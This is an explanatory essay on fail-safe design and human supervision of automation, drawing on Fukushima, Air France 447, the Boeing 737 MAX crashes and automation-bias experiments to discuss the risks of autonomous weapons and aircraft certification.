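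The closing signal was not the only cause. The crew had shut one of the valves minutes before the wave because the reactor was cooling too quickly. Investigators could not establish how far some of the other valves moved before their motors lost power too. Because the panel was dark, the operators did not know whether the condensers were working. Managers at the plant's emergency centre assumed for hours that they were, and the fuel began to melt that evening.

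No component had to malfunction for the valves to close. The designers had treated a loss of control power as a reason to suspect a leak, and closing the valves would have been right if a pipe had broken. But that day a flood had caused the power loss and left the plant without its other cooling, so it needed the condensers.

### Holding fire as a safe state

Holding fire, the obvious safe state for a weapon, is safe only in some situations. If a drone that searches roads for military vehicles develops a fault and holds fire, its owners usually just miss a target, and the people on the road are safer. But a ship under attack may not survive if its gun stops firing, and an air-defence battery that shuts itself down may leave a city undefended. The safe state may even vary for a single ship. If the identification data are doubtful, its gun should stop in a busy harbour in peacetime, but the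 captain may reasonably prefer it to continue when the ship is under attack at sea.

The voting rule in a reactor already reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. If failures are independent and each channel also has a 0.001 chance of voting for an unnecessary shutdown, the chance that two or more of the four do so together is about 6 in a million, which is 1,500 times the chance of missing a necessary shutdown. This bias makes sense because an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. A weapon that required three votes out of four before firing would fail to fire far more often than it fired wrongly. Engineers can build either system, but they cannot determine from the circuit diagram which mistake is worse, so the commander has to decide this for each mission and revise the decision when the mission changes.

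Fukushima is also a reason for caution about what triggers the safe state. A blank radar screen might mean a broken cable, in which case holding fire is sensible, or an enemy might be jamming the radar to cover an attack. Nobody gains from tripping a reactor unnecessarily, but an enemy who learns that a weapon stops when it loses a signal has an easy way to disarm it.

Some machines also have to do something difficult to reach safety. In their report, Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite navigation and may lose its communications link. The developers wanted it to retrace its path and land safely, which requires working sensors and navigation when something else has failed. An armed drone that flies home after a fault also brings its warhead back to its own side. Safety devices inside munitions can keep a warhead from exploding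 before it has armed, but they cannot determine whether an armed weapon should turn back.

Fail-safe design is still an option for weapons. It works best when failing to fire does little harm, as in most attacks on vehicles or buildings that will still be there the next day. It is least suited to defending ships and cities, where armed forces have relied on autonomous weapons the longest.

### A thousand weapons with the same flaw

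Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones in one operation, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong object. The army should expect about one mistaken attack. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 drones run the same program, and that it has a single flaw triggered by an unusual condition in one operation out of 1,000. For example, the program might mistake a certain kind of bus for a missile launcher when there is snow on the roof. Nothing goes wrong in 999 operations, but every drone attacks a bus in the other one, so the average is still one mistaken attack per operation. A commander would certainly want to know which of the two fleets he had, but he couldn't tell from a test report that gave only the average error rate.

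Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes, since drones in different places see different things. But *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, takes the worse extreme seriously. It warns of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons turn on their own side at once because of a software error, hacking, or an enemy who has learned how to manipulate them. The damage depends on how dangerous the task is and on how much the weapons can do before somebody stops them. If a person must approve each attack, people learn of the problem from the first few mistakes, but an autonomous weapon could continue attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

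People can share flaws too. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island did, and soldiers with identical training may misjudge the same situation. Once engineers find a flaw in identical software, they can correct it in every weapon, while retraining thousands of soldiers is slow. But the correction comes after the first operation in which the flaw appears, which may be too late if a thousand weapons are in the air.

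Scharre proposes keeping a person as the fail-safe. The events at Salem partly support this. Operators there shut down the reactor both times the automatic shutdown failed. They could do so because they had other instruments to consult, a switch that worked by a different mechanism, and up to half a minute to act. An operator who has only the drone's own label and a link that the enemy can jam is not an independent check.

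Diversity should help with autonomous weapons too, though less than a simple calculation suggests. An army could equip its drones with two recognition programs from different companies and require both to agree before an attack. If both companies trained their programs on the same photographs, the programs would probably share many errors, as the students' programs did. A second sensor that measures something else, such as heat or radar reflection, is a better choice because a painted decoy that fools a camera may still be cold, although the enemy could heat it.

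Commanders can also limit how many weapons an undiscovered flaw affects at once by launching a few first and checking what they hit before sending the rest. This works against fixed targets but is much less useful when commanders launch a thousand drones together to overwhelm a defence that could shoot down ten.

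## Air France 447 and the experiments on people who supervise automation

A person can serve as the fail-safe only if they can take over when the automation stops, as airline pilots must be ready to do on every flight. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its autopilot over the Atlantic and hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds later. All 228 people on board died, although the engines and the flight controls worked normally throughout.

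### From 35,000 feet to the sea

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), draws on flight recorders that searchers raised from the seabed almost two years after the crash. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots flew on towards a band of storms near the equator. The less experienced of them, aged 32, was at the controls.

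An airliner works out its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each feeding a separate computer. The flight controls normally use the middle of the three speeds and reject any reading that strays too far from the other two. Like the voting among a reactor's four channels, this can fail when one cause affects several sensors at once. On Flight 447, all three probes met the same ice crystals, which probably blocked them at almost the same time.

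At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured airspeeds no longer agreed, and the automatic thrust control then disconnected too. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The computers also changed the control law, the rules for converting movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. Under "normal law" the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but under "alternate law", which now applied, they only warn of one.

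A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Air stops flowing smoothly over it, and the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to recover by lowering the nose.

The aircraft had begun to roll to the right. The pilot flying took the controls, moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, and pulled back. Within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued.

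Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, an automated voice began repeating "stall". The pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned to the cockpit, roughly a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. Nobody in the cockpit said that it had stalled. It hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon.

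Ice made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The readings failed again later, this time because of the stall.

### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on angle-of-attack sensors, which need good airflow. Largely to avoid false alarms, the designers made the computers discard the sensors' readings whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, which is slower than any airliner should fly. But in the stall the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots even though the aircraft was moving much faster. The warning, which had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, stopped just as the captain returned.

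When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. According to the BEA, he responded at least twice by raising the nose, which was the wrong action, and the warning stopped.

This defect may not have decided the outcome. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned to the cockpit, and that only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered. But the same defect could easily appear in a weapon. Suppose designers suppress a "target uncertain" alert when the camera image is too poor for the software to estimate its confidence. The alert would then stay off in fog or smoke, and an operator might take that as a good sign. A separate "confidence unknown" alert would avoid this.

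### Why nobody recognised the stall

As at Three Mile Island, the crew had many alarms but no message identifying the cause. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the central display did not warn that they were unreliable. It listed the consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have led the crew to think that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

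The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show which way to steer, may also have misled the pilot. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared by themselves in a different mode. Just before the long stall warning began, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which is true only under normal law.

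Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had trained for stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they were expecting the warning. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings a few months before the accident, but it did not show the stream of failure messages that appeared in the real event.

The BEA compared the crew of Air France 447 with earlier crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant, and none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. This suggests that the accident was not simply the result of bad piloting. The evidence from Davis-Besse is similar, because a crew there had made the same mistake as the one at Three Mile Island, with the same kind of reactor. But the earlier Airbus crews had not departed seriously from their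 flight path. The investigators offered several explanations for why the Air France pilot kept pulling back on the stick, including stress and a wish to climb out of the cloud, but could not choose among them. The aircraft's design and the pilots' training explain the missed diagnosis better than they explain the climb.

### The manslaughter verdicts

A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in April 2023, finding negligence but no certain causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

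The appeal judges reasoned that a fault can establish guilt if it contributed to the deaths, even if it was not the only cause, according to AFP's *Crash du Rio-Paris*. Airbus knew of 20 cases of high-altitude icing before the crash, and the court held that the company had underestimated the danger and failed to inform airlines properly. Air France had not trained its pilots for such a combination of failures. The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). This goes further than the investigators did. They do not assign blame, but they listed the crew's control inputs among the causes. The verdict is not final, since both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, as Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris* reports.

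Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. Until then, the companies and the regulators had considered the risk under control because there was a procedure for unreliable speed readings. Crews were not using the procedure, and nobody had treated that as a warning. An army could make a similar mistake if it recorded "operator can abort" as a safeguard without checking how often operators abort when they should.

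### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator has to watch for failures and take over when one occurs.

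The automation then deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. Manual skill fades when people do not use it, and so does knowledge of the system, because people recall most easily what they use often. An operator also needs a current picture of what the system is doing, and an emergency leaves little time to form one. Bainbridge noted that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

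Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. More fundamentally, she argued that if a computer makes a decision because it can handle more information faster than a person, the person supervising it cannot check in real time that the decision is right.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators practise least. In the six months before the Air France crash, the pilot flying logged 368 hours but made only 16 landings, one for every 23 hours. His more experienced colleague made nine landings in 204 hours. Simulators can make up for some of this lost practice, but Bainbridge pointed out that they can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated.

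A soldier who supervises a very accurate weapon is in an even worse position. If the weapon chose the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, the first mistake most operators saw would be the one they had to stop.

### Modes and surprises

Bainbridge wrote mostly about systems that fail. In the 1990s the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied cases where automation works as designed but does something its operators don't expect. They called these cases automation surprises. Pilots react by asking what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

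Many surprises begin with mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. The usual example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If the autopilot was in its other descent mode, it would have treated the entry as a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Pilots set both values with the same knob, and little more than a decimal point distinguished them on the display.

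For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. The pilots had few problems with routine tasks. Gaps in their knowledge of the automation's modes appeared mainly in unusual and urgent situations, such as an aborted take-off, when they had the least time to work things out.

Older machines changed mode when somebody moved a switch. Modern ones can also change in response to sensor readings or programmed limits, so an operator who has touched nothing may still be wrong about the mode. On flight 447, the flight director changed mode without any action by the crew. The only sign was a small label at the top of the display, and neither pilot mentioned it. The same confusion could arise with a weapon that can either recommend targets or engage them, so its mode should be unmistakable and it should never switch to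 engaging targets by itself.

### Automation bias in the laboratory

Investigators cannot tell from an accident whether the same people would have done better without the machine, because an accident has no control group. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students track a target and respond to changes on a set of gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced changes and recommended actions. All the students could see the gauges and had been told, correctly, that the gauges were always right.

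The aid was usually right too, but a few times it failed to announce a change. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. Missing an event that the aid failed to announce is called an omission error. At other times the aid gave bad advice that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Following such advice is called a commission error.

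The researchers studied the moments when the aid failed, so their experiment does not prove that it was useless. An aid that is right nearly all the time can improve the average result even if people handle its failures badly. But a weapon's operator is supposed to help precisely when the automation fails.

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in 1998 in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator whose automation sometimes failed. When nothing else alerted the pilots to a failure, they missed it about 55 per cent of the time. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments were normal. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not existed.

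*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) recounts a more recent field experiment with 758 consultants, who were also professionals but did office work on which no lives depended. AI assistance lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), in which sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft and scanned their instruments well, even those who said they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

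Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better. If so, an hour of attentive supervision does more to maintain them than an hour of waiting for an alarm, but 16 pilots are too few to be sure.

The result fits flight 447 only partly. The crew failed to recognise a fault in their instruments, as Casner would predict. But the pilot also handled the aircraft badly, making large, abrupt movements of the stick in a part of the flight where airline pilots almost never fly manually. These pilots had neglected a skill they once practised, whereas many operators of autonomous weapons will never have learned to identify targets unaided, because they will never have done that job without the software.

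### Experiments on military judgements

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest military experiment on automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could receive advice, which they were told came from a human analyst or an AI, and then change their answer.

In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers trust a system more than they should, but the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test the effect of a course.

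*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants looked briefly at images and judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

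Siddique proposes that safety engineers finish their own analysis before they look at an AI's, so that its answer does not narrow their search. This seems like good advice for targeting too, though an independent first judgement is probably worth much more when the person has good evidence to base it on. Holbrook's participants chose an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. They had seen each image only briefly, so they may have had little reason to trust their own judgement.

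The review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) covers 35 studies published over the previous decade. It found that automation bias depends on many factors, including professional experience, knowledge of AI, and how hard it is to verify an answer. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help, and both very technical and very simple ones could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people.

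### What these studies cannot show

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public with a few minutes of training, whereas an air-defence operator spends months on one system. No experiment described here used serving weapon crews, so they don't measure how often such a crew would approve a wrong target.

The simulation also put nobody's life at risk, and it is hard to know which way this distorts the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later study that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their performance, so real responsibility might make soldiers more careful. But fear and overload might make them check less, even when they have every reason to concentrate, as the crew of flight 447 did.

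Experiments also differ from real operations in how often the automation fails. A researcher who has only an hour with each participant must make the aid fail several times, while a good weapon system might run for months without an obvious mistake. Participants soon learn that their aid is fallible, but real operators may not, in which case experiments would understate the problem.

Military accidents involve actual weapon crews and real stakes. Investigators have written about crews' trust in the Patriot system and about what the crew of USS Vincennes believed they saw on their screens. Such cases show that the problem occurs in combat, but not how often. Both the experiments and the accidents suggest that it is reasonable to expect automation bias in weapon crews, but the published figures should not be used directly to calculate risk.

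### How far training and displays help

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts and teams have it too. Several experiments have reduced the bias, though.

In a study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues trained some participants to avoid automation bias. The trained participants made fewer commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) but just as many omission errors (missing a problem the automation didn't flag). Pairs made as many errors as individuals.

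Experiencing failure seems to work better than a lecture. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) found that practice in varied and unpredictable scenarios prepared pilots better for a surprise than practice in a fixed order. The BEA had found something close to this missing from training at Air France, where pilots more or less knew which failure was coming.

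Better displays can help too. The BEA suggested that a visual stall warning and information about the angle of attack might have let the crew of flight 447 correct their misunderstanding of the situation. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) tested a display for a simulated combat aid that identified soldiers as friendly or "unknown". Participants who knew how often the "unknown" signal was correct relied on it more appropriately. But an army can give its soldiers that figure only if it has measured it, and an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time on a test range may be less accurate at the front.

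After the crash, regulators changed the rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Airlines already had simulators, regular checks on every pilot and a system for reporting incidents, so they could add new exercises to existing training. An army that fields a new drone in wartime may have no simulators, regular checks or reporting system. It may also change the software every few weeks, and some of what the operators have learned will then be wrong.

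### Seconds to intervene

The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds before the long stall warning and never understood the situation in the four and a half minutes available. If a ship's radar detects an approaching missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 50 seconds. In that time an operator would have to notice that the computer's classification might be wrong, find other evidence, decide and act.

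Yet under half a minute was enough time for the operators at Salem. They did not need to know why the automatic shutdown had failed, because using one switch was the right response to almost any cause. The pilots of Air France 447 had to work out what was wrong first, because the correction for flying too slowly makes things worse if the aircraft is flying too fast.

Pressing a weapon's abort button is as quick as tripping a reactor. If holding fire is safe, as when a drone is attacking a parked truck, the operator can simply abort whenever anything looks odd, so a few seconds may be enough. If holding fire could be dangerous, as on the ship, the operator has to work out what is happening before deciding, and probably can't do so in time.

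Software that explains itself does not solve this problem. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider an imaginary AI that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. They argue that if its advice takes too long to understand, a controller may ignore the AI from then on or follow the advice without understanding it. They base this on an analysis of the task and have not measured it, but a weapon operator with less time would probably do no better.

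Some engagements could allow more time. A drone that has found a building could circle until a person has studied the image and confirmed the attack. This gives the operator time to understand the scene, but it requires a working radio link, and the drone is exposed while it waits. A moving target may also escape. An operator who supervises 20 drones would still face Bainbridge's problem each time one of them needed a decision about a street the operator had not been watching.

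Planners who expect too much protection from the operator can underestimate the number of mistaken attacks. If software proposes 1,000 targets and ten are wrong, a planner who assumes that operators catch 95 per cent of errors expects less than one mistaken attack. If operators catch only 35 per cent, as the students did with bad advice, six or seven mistaken attacks go ahead. The rate for a trained crew could lie almost anywhere between these two.

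An army could measure how often weapon crews fail to notice a wrong target by planting wrong targets in their exercises. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray pictures, which keeps the screeners alert and records how many they miss. Trainers could hardly do this during live operations, because a crew that failed to notice the wrong target might fire. The measured rate would therefore come from crews who knew they were in an exercise.

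## The Boeing 737 MAX and the certification of aircraft software

In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had considered during development that MCAS might activate wrongly. It rated the hazard as moderate because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds, although the crew of flight 447 had failed to recognise a stall in 2009 before their aircraft hit the sea.

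The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies airliners in the European Union.

### Severity classes and probability targets

A manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, listing the aircraft's functions and working out what would happen if each one failed. Engineers classify each failure by its worst likely effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the company must develop any software involved.

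| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or reduced control of the aircraft | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope; some people may die | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and most of the people on board | 1 in a billion | A |

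The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 system failures could destroy an aircraft and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

For catastrophic failures a low probability is not enough. The aircraft must also survive any single fault, however unlikely the fault seems.

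If engineers wrongly classify a catastrophic failure as major, they allow it to happen 10,000 times as often, and they may also accept a design that depends on a single part.

### What the software level requires

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a relay wears out, but software does not wear out. If it contains an error, it will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the error arise. Regulators therefore give software a level from A to E instead of a failure rate. Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety.

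The industry standard DO-178C, published in 2011, lists what a developer must do at each level, with 71 objectives for level A, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. At the higher levels, somebody other than the author must check more of the work. Developers write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must remove or justify any code that serves none.

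Testing also gets stricter at higher levels. A simplified version of the rule in MCAS is to push the nose down if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is above a limit. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once, so one test in which all three conditions hold would be enough for this rule. Level B also requires a test in which at least one condition does not hold. At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

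The rule could pass all four tests and still be dangerous, because the tests check whether the code meets the requirement, not whether the requirement is safe. The requirement for MCAS allowed it to act on the reading of a single sensor.

### Three billion hours

It would be simpler to run the finished software for long enough to measure its failure rate. For catastrophic failures nobody has the time.

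Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in any hour, and engineers run it for *n* hours without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To be 95 per cent confident, the engineers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can say only that the system's failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 hours. If the system fails once during the test, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n* failures per hour, where *n* is the number of hours tested.

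For a major failure, with a target of one in 100,000, the test would take 300,000 hours. A hundred simulators running day and night could finish it in about four months. For a catastrophic failure, the test would take three billion hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The test conditions must also resemble real flying, and if the developers change the software, strictly speaking they have to start the test again.

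Certification therefore relies on the design and on how carefully people developed it. For hardware, engineers combine the measured failure rates of individual parts and show that the aircraft can survive the loss of any one of them. For software, they show that they met the objectives DO-178C sets for its level. The standard does not attach a failure rate to any level, so an inspector who accepts level A software is judging the developers' methods. This approach has worked well for ensuring that software meets its requirements, but it gives much less protection when the requirements are wrong.

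### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during the preliminary design that these engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, counteracted this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, also gives a commercial reason for the system, which is that pilots would not need simulator training if the MAX handled very much like the previous model.

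MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It measured the angle of attack with one of the aircraft's two sensors and did not check that reading against the other. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would act again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

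The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

The FAA later convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing did not consistently update the safety documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. It also raises the question of whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody dealt with the effects of changing MCAS from a fairly harmless function to a much more aggressive one.

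### Why Boeing rated the failure as "major"

In 2012, Boeing first assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, and its pilots recovered by pulling back on the control column. Boeing rated the failure "major" and kept that rating after it changed MCAS in 2016.

KNKT's account of the later tests is inconsistent. It first relays Boeing's explanation that pilots had tried the larger movement at low speed and found it even less serious than the high-speed case, but in its own analysis it writes that the simulator tests never reached 2.5 degrees. Either way, the tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement without its cause, a false angle-of-attack reading. Such a reading also makes the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree, but the simulator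 crews did not have to deal with these effects.

The rating also depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill, promptly take the load off the column with the trim switches, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, which also gave a reaction time of about three seconds.

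Engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. They concluded that this would be no worse than a single activation, because the pilots would completely undo each movement of the stabiliser before the next. But if a crew reverses only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, five activations leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of position.

A "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have required two further analyses. In one, engineers take each component and work out what happens if it fails. In the other, called a fault tree, they start from the accident and work backwards to every combination of faults that could cause it. KNKT believes the component analysis could have identified the dependence on a single sensor. Boeing's confidence in the pilots had lowered the rating to "major", which required neither analysis, so nobody had to examine the design closely enough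 to show how much depended on the pilots.

### What the three crews did

The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. Mechanics had just replaced the left-hand sensor, and the new one read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook from take-off to the end of the flight, about 96 minutes. He worked out that his own instruments were wrong, gave control to the first officer, and was reaching for a checklist when an off-duty pilot sitting behind them warned that the aircraft was diving.

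After several more nose-down movements, the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They then flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

The captain reported that the speed and altitude displays disagreed, but did not mention the shaking column or the switches he had used. The airline's safety department acknowledged his report at about 8.30 the next morning, after the same aircraft had crashed. The Belfer Center commentary compares this flight with the incident at Davis-Besse, where a crew also survived a fault and other operators did not hear of it in time.

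Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta early on 29 October with a different crew and hit the sea about 13 minutes later, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. All 189 people on board died. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first nose-down movement, faster than Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the trim switches until the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds. Over the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but not fully at the end. By then the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds, while the regulations allow designers to require at most 75 pounds, for a short time and with both hands.

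On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the symptoms to the flight manual and told pilots who noticed them to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from the captain's sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the other sensor's. After the second nose-down movement, the crew discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them. The stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash they seem to have switched the motor back on, probably because they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They made two brief nose-up corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

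By then Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of these aircraft, the first in May 2017. If all of them had flown day and night for 22 months, they would have totalled about six million hours. Two crashes from the same cause in six million hours is more than 300 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure, and the true ratio must be much higher because the aircraft flew far fewer hours.

The crew from Bali survived the failure, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit and took more than three and a half minutes to diagnose the problem, compared with the three seconds in the guidance. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches and still lost the aircraft. Some people have nevertheless used the Bali crew's survival to blame the crews who died. KNKT did find faults outside Boeing, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports.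 For example, the engineer who fitted the replacement sensor had not recorded the test values that would have shown whether it was accurate. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not allowed for the effect of many simultaneous alerts, and it recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for this effect.

### When the manufacturer checks its own work

US law allows the FAA to authorise a company's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. According to FAA guidance quoted by KNKT, heavy workloads limit the agency's own staff to checking "a small fraction of the whole". Boeing's employees therefore made many of the official findings that the MAX complied with the regulations.

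JATR accepted delegation, which most aviation authorities use, provided that the regulator supervises it properly. On the MAX, the FAA office responsible for Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of important parts of the project. The office knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. JATR also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

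Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function, and the Lion Air crews could not learn about it from the manual.

Another weakness was that Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a change to an aircraft first approved in 1967. Under the rule for changed products, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and anything they affect. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes. Nobody submitted an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote in his covering letter that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

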